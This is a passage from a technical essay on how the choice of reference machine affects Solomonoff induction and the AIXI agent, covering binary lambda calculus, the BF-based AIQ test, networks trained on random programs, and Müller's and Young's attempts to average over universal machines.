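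Orseau also asked why the list should consist of Turing machines at all, which is a harder question. Tom Everitt, another researcher in the discussion, asked whether one can call a reference machine small without first choosing a language to describe it in. The records support his doubt. Hooper found a universal machine with one state and two symbols by using four tapes instead of one, but its table needs an entry for each combination of symbols on the four tapes. Even for a single machine, the length of the description depends on the notation. Margenstern needs at least 54 letters to write the table of the machine with 6 states and 4 symbols with Minsky's abbreviations, and 72 without them.

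One could try to settle the choice of reference machine by picking the language in which interpreters for all other languages are shortest. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that the total probability is limited, so making some programs shorter must make others longer. At the extreme, the chosen language would be excellent for writing interpreters and bad for writing anything else.

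### Programs that never answer

Abram Demski proposed comparing languages by how easily their programs fall into an infinite loop without output. No universal language can avoid such programs completely. Demski suggested either adding power to languages whose programs always give a result or restricting universal languages so that fewer programs fail, though he expected no perfect point between the two.

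*Binary Lambda Calculus* reports the first bits of the probability that a random program in the language finishes with a result, which put the probability between 1/32 and 1/8. So more than seven in eight random programs never finish. This overstates the share Demski had in mind, because it includes programs that keep producing output, such as one that prints 1s forever, and an environment is supposed to keep responding.

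AIXI can avoid an action because some programs stop responding after it. In Hutter's formula, a program contributes to the value of a plan only if it returns an observation and a reward in every cycle until the end of the agent's life. Suppose the agent acts for two cycles and there are two programs of equal weight. One gives a reward of 1 for every action. The other does the same for the right lever but loops forever once the agent pulls the left one. The expected total reward is 2 for pulling the right lever twice but only 1 for any plan that starts with the left lever. AIXI therefore avoids the left lever, although neither program ever returns a low reward for pulling it. A language in which certain actions often lead to loops would make AIXI avoid those actions, much as a threat of hell would.

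A low share of silent programs does not by itself make a machine good. If the machine that predicts darkness after a thousand sunrises printed 0s forever instead, it would produce endless output for more than 99.9% of random inputs but put nearly all of its weight on a single trivial hypothesis. Demski's measure would be more useful for comparing languages that nobody designed to score well on it.

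### Redundancy and the weight of a bit

The comparisons so far assume that each additional bit halves a program's weight. Imafuku (2025), in *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine*, a preprint from October of that year, derives this factor from the machine instead. Its programs consist of a core, which does the work, and a wrapper, such as comments or idle instructions, which has no effect on the output. The derivation has these steps:

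1. Treat all programs up to some maximum length as equally probable.
2. A shorter core leaves more room for a wrapper, so it appears in more of these programs.
3. If the number of possible wrappers grows by a factor μ with each additional symbol, adding one bit to the core divides the number of programs that contain it by about μ.
4. As the maximum length increases, the weight of a core of L bits becomes proportional to μ^(−L).

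If every string of bits can serve as a wrapper, μ is 2 and the result is Solomonoff's rule. With μ = 1.5, the four-bit difference between Alternate and Switch on machine A would give odds of about 5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Imafuku compares a machine with a small μ to a "hot" physical system, because it gives more of its weight to long programs, much as particles spread over more energy levels at a higher temperature.

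The argument is only a proof sketch, with a serious gap when μ is below 2. A universal machine has nearly 2^L programs of L bits, because a program can include arbitrary bits that it reads and ignores. If each additional bit divides a program's weight by only 1.5, the long programs together outweigh the short ones, and the total is infinite. Imafuku concedes that the sums may diverge and assumes that the ratios between them still approach a limit. But for a universal binary machine, the sums are already infinite before they reach the point where Imafuku takes that limit. The simple formula then gives no probabilities, so AIXI could not use it in place of Solomonoff's rule.

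Even where the derivation works, it does not select a machine. What counts as core or wrapper depends on the machine, and Imafuku says that no machine's way of dividing them is privileged. The derivation also assumes that wrappers are equally plentiful for every output. In an ordinary language, some tasks may have many more equivalent programs than others, and Solomonoff's sum already counts them all.

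### Adding the agent's actions

None of these candidates was designed to take actions as input. A record-setting Turing machine would need an extra tape for the actions and more instructions to read it, so it would no longer be the machine that set the record.

Binary lambda calculus and the combinator languages can represent the actions as a list whose later items are not yet available. A program takes an action from the list, returns an observation and a reward, and continues with the rest. If it tries to take the next action too early, it and the agent wait for each other forever. This enforces the rule against looking ahead, but increases the number of programs that stop responding. A LISP program that reads an action too early gets stuck in the same way.

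The labels of the actions matter too. Suppose there are two actions, which the designer represents by the bits 0 and 1, and the environment returns only a reward of 0 or 1. In binary lambda calculus the 4-bit program 0010 is then a complete environment. It copies each action to the reward, so action 1 always pays and action 0 never does. The opposite environment has to flip every bit, and a straightforward program for that takes 70 bits:

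```
(λ 1 1) (λ λ 1 (λ λ λ 1 (3 F T) (5 5 2)))     with T = λ λ 2 and F = λ λ 1
```

If these were the only two programs, AIXI would begin with odds of 2^66 to 1 that action 1 is the rewarded action. Swapping the labels would give the same odds for the other action.

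## Languages picked for experiments

Swapping two action labels in binary lambda calculus can reverse odds of 2^66 to 1. Anyone who runs an experiment has to choose such labels and every other detail of the language. Legg and Veness (2011) faced these choices in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they turned Legg-Hutter intelligence into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

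### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness accepted that no universal machine is the standard one, and asked what different kinds of machine would test. A machine resembling LISP gives short programs to environments built from lists, so a test based on it favours agents that are good with lists. One resembling Prolog favours environments that follow logical rules. A very simple machine favours small abstract puzzles like those in human IQ tests. A complicated machine's shortest programs might describe bizarre environments unless its designers modelled it on the real world, which is far more work. They therefore began with a very simple machine.

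They used BF, Urban Müller's language of eight instructions. A BF program works on a row of cells, and a pointer marks the current one:

```
>  <    move the pointer right or left
+  -    add 1 to the current cell, or subtract 1
,  .    read a symbol from the input, or write one to the output
[  ]    repeat the enclosed instructions until the current cell is 0
```

BF is easy to sample because nearly any string of instructions will run and one extra symbol can mark the end. The test turns a program into an environment by putting the agent's actions on the input tape and running the program once per cycle. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. An attempt to write more ends the cycle. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments need not be deterministic. They discarded programs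 that never read or never write, and programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within that limit.

An agent's score is its average total reward over many random programs. Longer programs come up less often, so the average needs no further weighting, and nobody has to calculate an environment's complexity. An earlier test, the C-test, did require this calculation, and finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion programs.

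The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards. This gives an agent that acts at random a score of 0 and removes some of the bias that comes from how actions and rewards are numbered. Suppose the cells hold the numbers 0 to 4, which also stand for the actions and for the rewards from −100 to +100. The program `,..` copies the agent's action to the reward and the observation, so action 4 earns the highest reward. With the sign reversed, action 0 earns the highest reward, and the two versions are equally likely. But an environment that gives the highest reward for action 2 needs a longer program, such as `,++..`, which adds 2 to the action and wraps around after 4.

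Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random ignores its experience. Freq picks the action with the best average reward so far, except in a fixed share of cycles, when it picks one at random. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error which actions bring reward in which situations. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI. With five symbols and 100,000 cycles per environment, the scores rose in the order listed here, with Random at 0 and MC-AIXI highest. Because MC-AIXI learns slowly, in shorter trials it did worse relative to the other agents, whose order did not change.

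The results stayed qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols, with the reward and observation in the opposite order, and with more computing time, but all of these variants are still BF. Legg and Veness call their result "one data point" and find some hope in BF being the first and only machine they tried. A different source of environments can give odd results. Legg and Veness describe a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used small worlds with 3, 6 or 9 states and random connections instead of programs. People did no better on it than simple Q-learning, perhaps because random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

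The AIQ test also provides little evidence about BF as a reference machine for AIXI, because BF only supplied the test environments. None of the six agents used BF as its prior, so any misleading threats in BF's short programs could not have discouraged them from trying an action. MC-AIXI, for example, has its own prediction method, which uses a limited stretch of recent history.

### Networks trained on random programs

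A language shapes a learner's beliefs if it generates the training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the outputs of random programs, one symbol at a time. With unlimited data and a network able to learn it perfectly, the predictions would match those of the Solomonoff prior for the machine that ran the programs, apart from differences caused by limits on running time and length.

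BrainPhoque is BF without the input instruction. A random BF program often skips whole blocks of its own code, so BrainPhoque draws each instruction only when the machine reaches it, which avoids choosing instructions that never run. Programs had 200 cells with 17 possible values each, and they stopped after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. Training took 500,000 steps with 128 sequences each, or 64 million in all.

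Larger networks predicted better, and every type of network beat a benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs that had produced the data. The benchmark is loose because it counts only one program per output, and that program may be longer than necessary. The networks also did somewhat better on tasks they had never seen. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, gained a little accuracy on 15 tasks such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. But their predictions quickly got worse on sequences four times as long as those in training.

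Only about 0.02% of the programs used to generate the training data produced an output that Grau-Moya and colleagues considered interesting. They fitted a simple model to the instructions in those programs and used it to generate new ones, choosing each instruction based on the previous two. This raised the share of interesting outputs to 2.5%, but they published before they could retrain the networks on the new data.

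The researchers also proved that this kind of change keeps the prior universal. Replacing the coin flips on the input tape with another computable distribution that assigns every finite string positive probability and every infinite string zero probability produces exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine. Fitting the instructions to interesting outputs therefore amounts to choosing a new reference machine by the researchers' taste. They say they would prefer a machine that gives more probability to tasks people care about.

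### Other sources of random data

Later work has moved further from a fixed universal machine. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) generates data with LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. The method feeds random characters to an LSTM with random weights, then uses some of its output as input for another random LSTM. Each pass adds structure that a predictor can learn. A transformer trained only on this data predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. Training on the random data first also made later training on real data faster and improved generalisation.

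Bloem proves that, for each n, n + 2 passes give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has on a universal machine that runs for n steps. This fraction shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the proof doesn't extend to the full Solomonoff prior. The distribution also depends on how the LSTMs' weights are drawn, and this choice replaces the choice of machine.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that training language models on neural cellular automata before text improved their perplexity, a measure of their uncertainty about the next word, by up to 6%. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a small network computes each cell's next state from its neighbours. This source of data is not meant to cover all programs. Code benefited most from simple rules, and mathematics and web text from more complex ones, so the best source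 depends on the task even within one family of random data.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a fixed program prior. It compares two ways of choosing programs in a BF-like language, whose outputs are used to train a neural network, the learner. One draws instructions independently at random. The other uses a second network, the generator, trained to write programs that help the learner improve. The generator gets a higher reward for programs whose outputs move the learner further in directions it has already been learning.

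The fixed prior did much worse than the generator. With the fixed prior, predictions of text, images, music and speech improved far more slowly as computing power increased. Cowsik and colleagues searched 164 million programs drawn from it for five kinds of number sequence and found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator also produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within its first 512 rounds. A third source, random grammars, worked better than the generator for text and code, which have a similar structure, but worse for images, music and speech.

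This is evidence that independent random instructions are not a practical source of training data. It does not identify a better reference machine, because what the generator tends to produce depends on the learner and on the reward. Cowsik and colleagues chose that reward after trying several on a small scale. They also used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so some information about the real world entered the experiment even though neither network trained on real data.

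Random data may matter less once enough real text is available. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares several synthetic sources, including cellular automata, and finds that their benefits shrink as the amount of natural language grows. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural language, training on that text several times worked better than every synthetic programme tested.

### When a predictor is only approximate

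The invariance theorem covers exact Solomonoff predictors, while trained networks are approximations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that this makes the choice of machine potentially much more expensive. Let η be the network's extra loss in bits compared with the exact predictor, averaged over sequences drawn from the prior. For an environment with a shortest program of K bits, the limits on total squared error grow in proportion to these quantities:

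```
exact predictor          K
approximate predictor    K + η · 2^K
```

Mistakes on rare sequences barely raise a network's average loss. Suppose a sequence begins with a string that has prior probability q. The network can predict by coin toss for η/q steps after that string while raising its average loss by at most η. If q is a millionth and η is 0.01, that allows 10,000 steps. Li and Teng prove that the exponential term is unavoidable for infinitely many environments.

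A 10-bit translator can add 10 to K. For the exact predictor, this adds 10 to the first expression, but for the approximate one it multiplies the term η · 2^K by 1,024. With η = 0.001, that term rises from about 1 at K = 10 to about 1,000 at K = 20 and about a million at K = 30. A network trained on one machine's outputs may therefore be nearly useless in environments that have short programs on another machine.

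These are worst cases, and a real network may not make its mistakes where they do the most damage. If environments occur as often as the prior predicts, the average extra error is only proportional to η. But the prior comes from the reference machine, so this result holds only if that machine's prior roughly matches the world.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Fernando Soler-Toscano developed the coding theorem method, which runs every small machine instead of picking one language. It starts each machine on a blank tape and counts how many halt with each string. The method is named after Leonid Levin's theorem that, for a universal machine that halts after printing a finite string, the total weight of the programs for a string is about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program. If a string accounts for 1/1,024 of the outputs, its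 estimated complexity is 10 bits.

There are 36 Turing machines with one state and two symbols if the last step before halting may also write a symbol. Six halt with output 0, six halt with output 1, and the other 24 run along the blank tape forever. There are 11,019,960,576 machines with four states and about 27 trillion with five. Counting all machines equally avoids the one-bit preference for endless 1s found in binary lambda calculus, if the machines run on a tape filled with 1s as well as on a blank one.

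Zenil and Delahaye also ran cellular automata and tag systems, and found that the resulting rankings of short strings correlate with those from Turing machines. Some correlation is bound to appear because most models produce short strings more often than long ones. If two rankings of the 14 strings of one to three bits both put shorter strings first but order strings of equal length at random, their expected rank correlation is already 0.79. Only agreement among strings of the same length would suggest that reasonable models of computation share a natural idea of simplicity beyond this preference for short strings.

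Even that evidence would be limited. People designed all these models around small tables of local rules, so any agreement between them may only reflect that shared design. The method also doesn't test the effects of actions, since its machines start on a blank tape and receive no input. Two priors can assign the same probability to every output string but different probabilities to what happens after an agent takes an action it hasn't tried.

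### Will any ordinary language do?

Some researchers think the problem has no practical importance and would accept any ordinary programming language, even FORTRAN-77. They argue that no ordinary language contains a trap that would make a predictor fail after a thousand bits. This is a good argument for prediction, because a translator can be as short as the 829-bit interpreter for BF.

The argument is weaker for an agent, since about ten bits of bias are enough to create a dogmatic prior. Legg and Veness expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they could practise first. The dogmatic prior, published four years later, is a counterexample because practice does not overcome it.

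An ordinary language might also favour a threat by accident. In BF, for example, cells start at 0, and in the AIQ test a 0 stands for the worst reward, −100. A program can punish the agent by writing an untouched cell, but to give +100 it first needs a `-` to turn the 0 into a 4.

Suppose AIXI uses this language as its prior and has been receiving a reward of −50 per cycle by following some policy. Some programs give −50 as long as the agent keeps to the policy and an extreme reward forever after it deviates. These programs differ in length only by the instructions in the table. The language has nine instructions and an end marker, so if all ten are equally likely, each extra instruction divides a program's weight by ten.

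| Sign of rewards | To pay −50 | After a deviation | Reward then | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | `+` | no instruction | −100 | 0.1 |
| As written | `+` | `-` | +100 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | `--` | no instruction | +100 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | `--` | `-` | −100 | 0.001 |

Together the threats have a weight of 0.101 and the promises 0.02. If these were the only programs, AIXI would expect about −67 per cycle from deviating, so it would keep to a policy that earns −50. The sign bit doesn't prevent this, because it balances threats and promises before the agent has any experience, and the rewards received so far upset that balance.

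The table shows that a harmless convention about empty cells can make threats more probable than promises. It doesn't prove that AIXI would get stuck on BF, because the full prior includes many shorter programs that connect the reward directly to the latest action, as `,..` does, and these would encourage AIXI to try something else. Nobody can compute the total effect over all programs.

In FORTRAN-77, dividing a whole number by zero normally stops the program, so an environment that divides by the agent's action stops responding when the agent chooses action 0. Such an environment gives AIXI a reason to avoid that action, just as a program that loops forever would. In JavaScript, the same division gives infinity and the program continues.

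## Averaging over all machines instead of choosing one

The accidental biases of ordinary languages seem to have no common direction, so averaging over many languages might cancel them. In a simple case, two machines are enough. Binary lambda calculus has a 36-bit program for endless 1s and a 37-bit program for endless 0s. A copy of the language that flips every output bit swaps these lengths, so the average of the two priors gives both sequences equal weight.

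Biases toward particular strings are harder to cancel, because there are infinitely many strings to favour. The average would have to cover all universal machines, and it can't weight them equally, since infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. The weights must therefore be unequal, and the rule for choosing them can't rely on a preferred machine.

### Machines that imitate each other

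Müller's 2010 paper *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* derives the weights from how easily the machines imitate one another. It starts with two machines, Nice and Bad. Nice is an ordinary language such as C++. Bad prints a fixed random string of a million bits if its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on Nice if the first bit is 1. The million-bit string has a probability of more than 1/2 on Bad and about 2^(−1,000,000) on Nice. Bad can imitate Nice after one extra bit, but Nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate Bad, because it has to receive the whole string. Müller conjectures that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general.

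Feeding a machine random bits, one at a time, turns this into weights. After each bit, the way the machine would process the rest of its input defines a machine too. Bad, for example, turns into Nice after reading a 1. The probability that a machine C has turned into a machine D after n bits is the share of n-bit strings that turn C into D. If the shortest translator from C to D has k bits, this probability is at least 2^(−k) after k bits.

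The random walk stays among universal machines. When one of the two possible bits would lead to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other bit. On Bad, a 0 leads to a machine that can print only the million-bit string, so the walk always takes the 1 and arrives at Nice.

Suppose that in the long run the walk has a fixed probability μ(D) of being at each machine D, wherever it started. These probabilities would form a stationary distribution, meaning that one more step leaves them unchanged:

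```
μ(D) = Σ μ(C) · P(C → D),   summed over all machines C
```

Here P(C → D) is the probability that one step turns C into D. The averaged prior would then be

```
P(x) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(x),     summed over all machines U
```

Averaging over all machines would give every string one definite probability without anyone having to choose a reference machine. It would also remove the unknown constant in Kolmogorov complexity.

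### An example with two machines

Suppose the earlier machine B can imitate A after 1 extra bit, while A can imitate B only after 10. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore all other machines and let each step of the walk try a whole translator. In each step, B turns into A with probability 1/2, and A turns into B with probability 1/1,024. Otherwise the machine stays as it is. In a stationary distribution, as much probability must flow from A to B as from B to A:

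```
μ(A) · 2^(−10) = μ(B) · 2^(−1)
μ(A) / μ(B)    = 2^9 = 512
```

So A has weight 512/513 and B has 1/513. A walk that starts at B leaves after two steps on average, then spends an average of 1,024 steps at A before returning. After the data 0101, the averaged prior gives a 93.9% probability that the next bit is 0, close to A's 94.1% and far from B's 6%.

If A needs a bits to imitate B and B needs b bits to imitate A, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 2^(a − b), which depends only on the difference between the two lengths. If both translators were 500 bits long, A and B would have equal weights, and the averaged probability of a 0 after 0101 would be 50%.

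Under this formula, a machine unfortunately gains weight by being bad at imitating others. For example, a dogmatic machine whose threshold ε is 2^(−1000) needs 1,000 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine might need only 200 to imitate the dogmatic one if the policy is simple, because 2^(−1000) has a short description. In a walk between these two machines, the dogmatic one would then have 2^800 times the weight of the ordinary one. Müller's rule penalises Bad for the long string it contains, but that penalty doesn't apply to the dogmatic machine, which contains nothing long.

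### Why the walk never settles

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs a series of machines from which the walk may never return.

The first of them, M1, reads its input in blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. It prints a single 1 for each block until it reads a block of only 0s, then passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine U. M2 is the machine M1 becomes after reading one block that contains a 1, M3 is the machine it becomes after two such blocks, and so on. Each machine is universal, because i zeros turn Mi into U. But a random block of i bits has only a 2^(−i) chance of being all zeros, and any other block turns Mi into the next machine in the series.

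The walk therefore avoids U with probability 1/2 at the first block, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on. After three blocks it has a 32.8% chance of still being in the series. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product is positive, which gives the walk a chance of about 0.289 of avoiding U at every block. The machines in the series are all different, since Mi prints i − 1 ones if it gets no more input.

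Each time the walk reaches M1, it thus has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning, so it visits M1 only finitely often. Because every universal machine can turn into every other, a standard theorem about random walks extends this result to all of them. In the long run, the probability of being at any given machine is zero, so the long-run probabilities do not add up to 1. Müller calls the construction the "Markoff Chaney Virus", after a character in the *Illuminatus!* novels who declares war on predictability.

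### Renaming the outputs

The paper's other proof explains the failure better. A renaming is a computable one-to-one mapping of the set of all strings onto itself, such as flipping every bit. Applying a renaming to everything a machine prints produces another machine. If some bit turns C into D, the same bit turns the renamed C into the renamed D, so renaming leaves all the probabilities of the walk unchanged. Any stationary distribution of the walk would be unique, so it would have to give each machine the same weight as its renamed version. The averaged prior would then give each string the same probability as its renamed version.

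This is desirable for flipped bits, since there is no good reason to consider 10111 simpler than 01000. But the set of all universal machines is closed under every renaming, including one that swaps the string 0 with Müller's random string of a million bits. The average would therefore have to give these two strings equal probability. By the same argument, all strings would have to be equally probable, which is impossible because there are infinitely many. An average that is neutral under every renaming would remove the preference for simple strings along with the biases it was meant to eliminate.

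Machine B could be machine A with certain pairs of outputs swapped. Swapping them again restores A, so a translator that makes A imitate B also makes B imitate A. The translator is then equally long in both directions, and the walk gives no extra weight to the machine that most people prefer.

### Smaller sets of machines

Müller also constructs infinite sets of machines that do have a stationary distribution. The construction uses a reset word, such as a particular string of ten bits, and a universal machine U that can imitate every machine with translators that don't contain this word. It then modifies every machine to restart as U whenever the reset word appears in its input. Random bits keep producing the word, so the walk keeps returning to U and can't drift forever through an endless series of machines.

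In such a set, the translator lengths limit how much the weights can differ. If C needs c bits to imitate D, and D needs d bits to imitate C, then

```
2^(−c)  ≤  μ(D) / μ(C)  ≤  2^d
```

For machines related like Nice and Bad, with Nice as C, these limits mean that Bad's weight can be anywhere from 2^(−1,000,000) to 2 times Nice's weight. They are compatible with Müller's conjecture but don't prove that an unnatural machine has a low weight.

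The set also favours one machine, the modified version of U. From the tenth step on, there is at least a 1/1,024 chance that the last ten bits were the reset word, so this machine has at least that share of the total weight. With a two-bit reset word, its share is at least a quarter. Choosing U and the reset word is therefore much the same as choosing a reference machine.

Müller uses renaming again to rule out any particular set of machines as the natural one to average over. Applying a renaming to all the machines in a suitable set produces another suitable set, in which the strings have swapped probabilities. If the first set makes 0 probable and the million-bit string improbable, some renamed set does the opposite, and nothing in the theory distinguishes the two sets.

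### Whether every attempt must fail

Müller gives renaming a physical meaning. If a physicist wants to measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, given by the positions and velocities of its particles, rounded so that the possible states can be listed, the physicist must first write that state as a string. One format might put the positions before the velocities, and another might do the reverse or use different units. If two formats each give every state its own string and a machine can carry out both, a renaming converts one into the other. The complexity of the gas then depends on the format. Reading a Turing machine's output from its tape involves the same choice. Müller expects any attempt to remove the constants from Kolmogorov complexity to face this ambiguity, and concludes that "all those attempts must fail".

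That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which concern only this walk and the sets of machines on which it runs. But the renaming argument also applies to any other rule that assigns probabilities to all universal machines and gives renamed machines equal weight. Each universal machine can print every string, so it has infinitely many different renamed versions. They would all have the same weight, so the total could not be 1. Changing the steps of the walk to penalise machines that are bad at imitating others would not help unless the new rule also treated some names differently from others.

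Ranking machines doesn't require scores that sum to 1. One proposal scores each machine by summing 2^(−c−d) over all other machines, where c and d are the lengths of the translators in the two directions. Renaming the machines doesn't change the scores, and each score is finite, although their sum is infinite. But a designer can raise a machine's score by giving it short translators to and from many slight variants of itself, so a high score doesn't show that a machine is natural.

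Part of Müller's conclusion, that no good rule could prefer some names to others, remains a conjecture. The proof would not apply to a rule that treated flipping every bit as harmless but gave less weight to machines whose outputs had gone through a complicated renaming. But the obvious way to measure how complicated a renaming is would be the length of its program, which requires a reference machine.

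AIXI's task fixes the meaning of the names for rewards, but not of those for observations or actions. Swapping rewards of 0 and 1 would reverse the agent's goal, because it tries to get as much reward as possible. An average that preserved the order of the rewards but treated all names for observations equally would still meet Müller's problem, because there are infinitely many ways to rename sequences of observations.

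### Learning the weights from data

One could also start with almost any weights and let data correct them. Young's hierarchical Solomonoff induction does this with a hyperprior H, which gives every universal machine a positive weight. The prediction is again an average:

```
P_H(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x),   summed over all machines U
```

The data are a collection of separate sequences in no particular order, like the documents from which a language model learns. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor can take them only as one long string, and their order in that string may add information that the collection didn't contain, for instance if somebody has sorted them. Young's alternative is based on a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. If the order of an infinite series of observations makes no difference to their probability, one can treat them as independent draws from an unknown source and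 assign a probability to each possible source. In Young's construction, the possible sources are machines. Young assumes, but does not prove, that de Finetti's mixture can be approximated from below for strings, as the theory requires.

After each sequence x, the rule multiplies the weight of every machine U by P_U(x). Suppose the hyperprior initially gives machines A and B half the weight each, and every sequence in the data is 01010. This fits Alternate but not Switch, so its probability is 1/8 on A and 1/128 on B. The table shows what the average predicts for a new sequence that begins with 0101:

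| Sequences seen so far | Odds, A to B | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 256 to 1 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 4,096 to 1 | 94.1% |

Only the weights of the machines carry over from one sequence to the next. Each machine starts every new sequence with all of its programs, so Switch is possible again. More data of this kind therefore can't raise the prediction above A's own 16/17.

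### The same priors again

Young proves that every average over all universal machines is the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, and that every universal machine's Solomonoff prior is such an average. Averaging is therefore no more objective than choosing one machine.

It follows from the work of Wood and colleagues that averaging several Solomonoff priors gives another Solomonoff prior. Each one is a weighted average over all monotone machines, so averaging them only changes the weights, and some universal machine has the new weights. Averaging over hyperpriors would also give a Solomonoff prior, for the same reason, so adding more levels doesn't help.

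To see why the other half holds, let T be the Solomonoff prior that someone wants to reproduce, and let C be any average that gives every universal machine a positive weight. T contains C with some positive weight, because it contains every distribution of this type. Choose a smaller positive number δ, remove that much of C from T, and scale up what is left so that its weights again add up properly. The result, T′, is still a Solomonoff prior, and

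```
T = (1 − δ) · T′ + δ · C
```

T′ is the prior of some universal machine, and C covers all of them. So T is an average over all universal machines in which one machine has nearly all the weight. With δ = 0.001, that machine has at least 99.9% of the weight. The proof shows that such weights exist but doesn't always provide a way to find them.

Young proves this for prediction, but the algebra uses nothing specific to prediction, so it should work for environments too. A dogmatic prior would then also be an average over all universal machines. Requiring AIXI to average therefore excludes nothing, because anyone who wants a particular prior can choose the weights that produce it. Young concludes only that if some class of natural machines has desirable properties for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

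Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, had found a similar equivalence for the machine's random input. Replacing fair coin flips with any computable distribution that gives each single infinite sequence probability zero yields the same class of priors, taken across all compatible universal machines. This moves the freedom of choice from the machine to its input distribution, whereas Young's theorem moves it to the weights over machines.

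Another difficulty with a hyperprior over universal machines is that no program can list exactly the machines that are universal. For any program q, one can build a machine that behaves like an ordinary universal machine while running q alongside, but stops for good if q ever halts. This machine is universal exactly when q never halts, so a program that could list exactly the universal machines could also be used to list exactly the programs that never halt, which no program can do. The hyperprior could include only machines with a proof of universality, but that would leave out some universal machines.

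Young's theorem makes the complete list unnecessary, because the hyperprior can cover all machines, universal or not, without changing the resulting class of priors. The data rule out many non-universal machines but never all of them, because for any finite collection of sequences, some non-universal machine can print them all. The remaining non-universal machines don't affect universality, since the universal machines always keep some weight.

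### What the data can correct

The hierarchical construction does gain a guarantee about collections of sequences. Suppose a machine S generates the sequences independently, and the hyperprior gives S the weight H(S). As with any mixture, the total extra loss in bits compared with predicting from S itself is then at most

```
−log₂ H(S)
```

This limit doesn't depend on the number of sequences, so the average extra loss per sequence falls to zero as the collection grows. If H(S) is 2^(−100), the total extra loss is at most 100 bits, or 0.01 bits per sequence after 10,000 sequences. If H(S) is 2^(−10,000), the limit for the same collection is one bit per sequence. The choice of weights has the same effect here as the choice of machine in ordinary prediction.

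The limit on the total requires S itself to be in the hyperprior. If the hyperprior covers only universal machines and S is not universal, Young proposes to use the weight of some universal machine U, reduced once for the code word that makes U imitate S. But U starts afresh on every sequence, so the loss from the code word can recur each time. In the example with A and B, the data always alternate, so a source that prints only alternating bits has no loss, while A loses 3 bits on every sequence because Alternate has a weight of 1/8.

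The average loss still falls to zero in this case if the hyperprior includes all universal machines. Some of them give Alternate half of their weight and lose 1 bit per sequence, while others give it 99.9% and lose about 0.0014 bits. As the collection grows, the weight moves toward machines with smaller and smaller losses. No machine's loss reaches zero, because a universal machine must keep some weight for other hypotheses. The total loss therefore has no fixed limit, but it grows more slowly than the number of sequences.

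Young describes training as a change of reference machine, since the updated average is equivalent to the prior of another universal machine. For AIXI, how much this helps depends on the data. Suppose the data are records of agents acting, and the hyperprior includes an ordinary machine and a version that is dogmatic about a policy π, with ε = 0.001. If every recorded agent followed π, both machines give the records the same probability, so the odds between them don't change. A record in which an agent deviated from π and later received a reward is 1,000 times as probable on the ordinary machine, because the dogmatic twins predict no reward after a deviation. Two such records shift the odds toward the ordinary machine by a factor of a million, and AIXI doesn't have to deviate itself.

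## Fitting the machine to the world or to what the agent knows

Training a hierarchical predictor on data produces a biased machine that predicts better because of its bias. So one could look for the machine with the most accurate biases instead of trying to remove every bias.

### The machine with the most built-in knowledge

In the 2011 discussion where Orseau suggested the smallest universal machine, Abram Demski argued that the best machine would in principle be the one that best predicts the agent's environment, which would be the one with the most built-in knowledge. He regards learning as a search for a better prior, since the weights that result from one observation serve as the prior for the next. On this view, no single prior is best for every agent.

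Knowledge protects an acting agent in a way that universality does not. Let w be the weight of the true environment, and measure value as average reward per cycle, between 0 and 1. AIXI picks the policy with the highest weighted average over all environments. Compared with the best policy for the true environment, AIXI's policy can gain at most 1 − w in all the others together. Its loss in the true environment, multiplied by w, cannot exceed that gain:

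```
AIXI's loss in the true environment  ≤  (1 − w) / w
```

With w = 0.999, AIXI loses at most about 0.001 per cycle, whatever threats make up the remaining weight. With w = 1/2, the limit is 1, which gives no protection. A predictor needs much less weight on the true source and loses at most ten bits even when that weight is 1/1,024.

The ideal machine by this standard would give the true environment nearly all the weight, but nobody could build it without already knowing the environment. Designers can still include what they do know, such as physics. Legg and Veness thought a complex reference machine should closely resemble the real world, so that challenges would appear in an intelligence test based on it about as often as they do in the world. As a middle course, they mention a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Such a machine might need only a few instructions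 to describe a falling ball, which would take a long program in BF.

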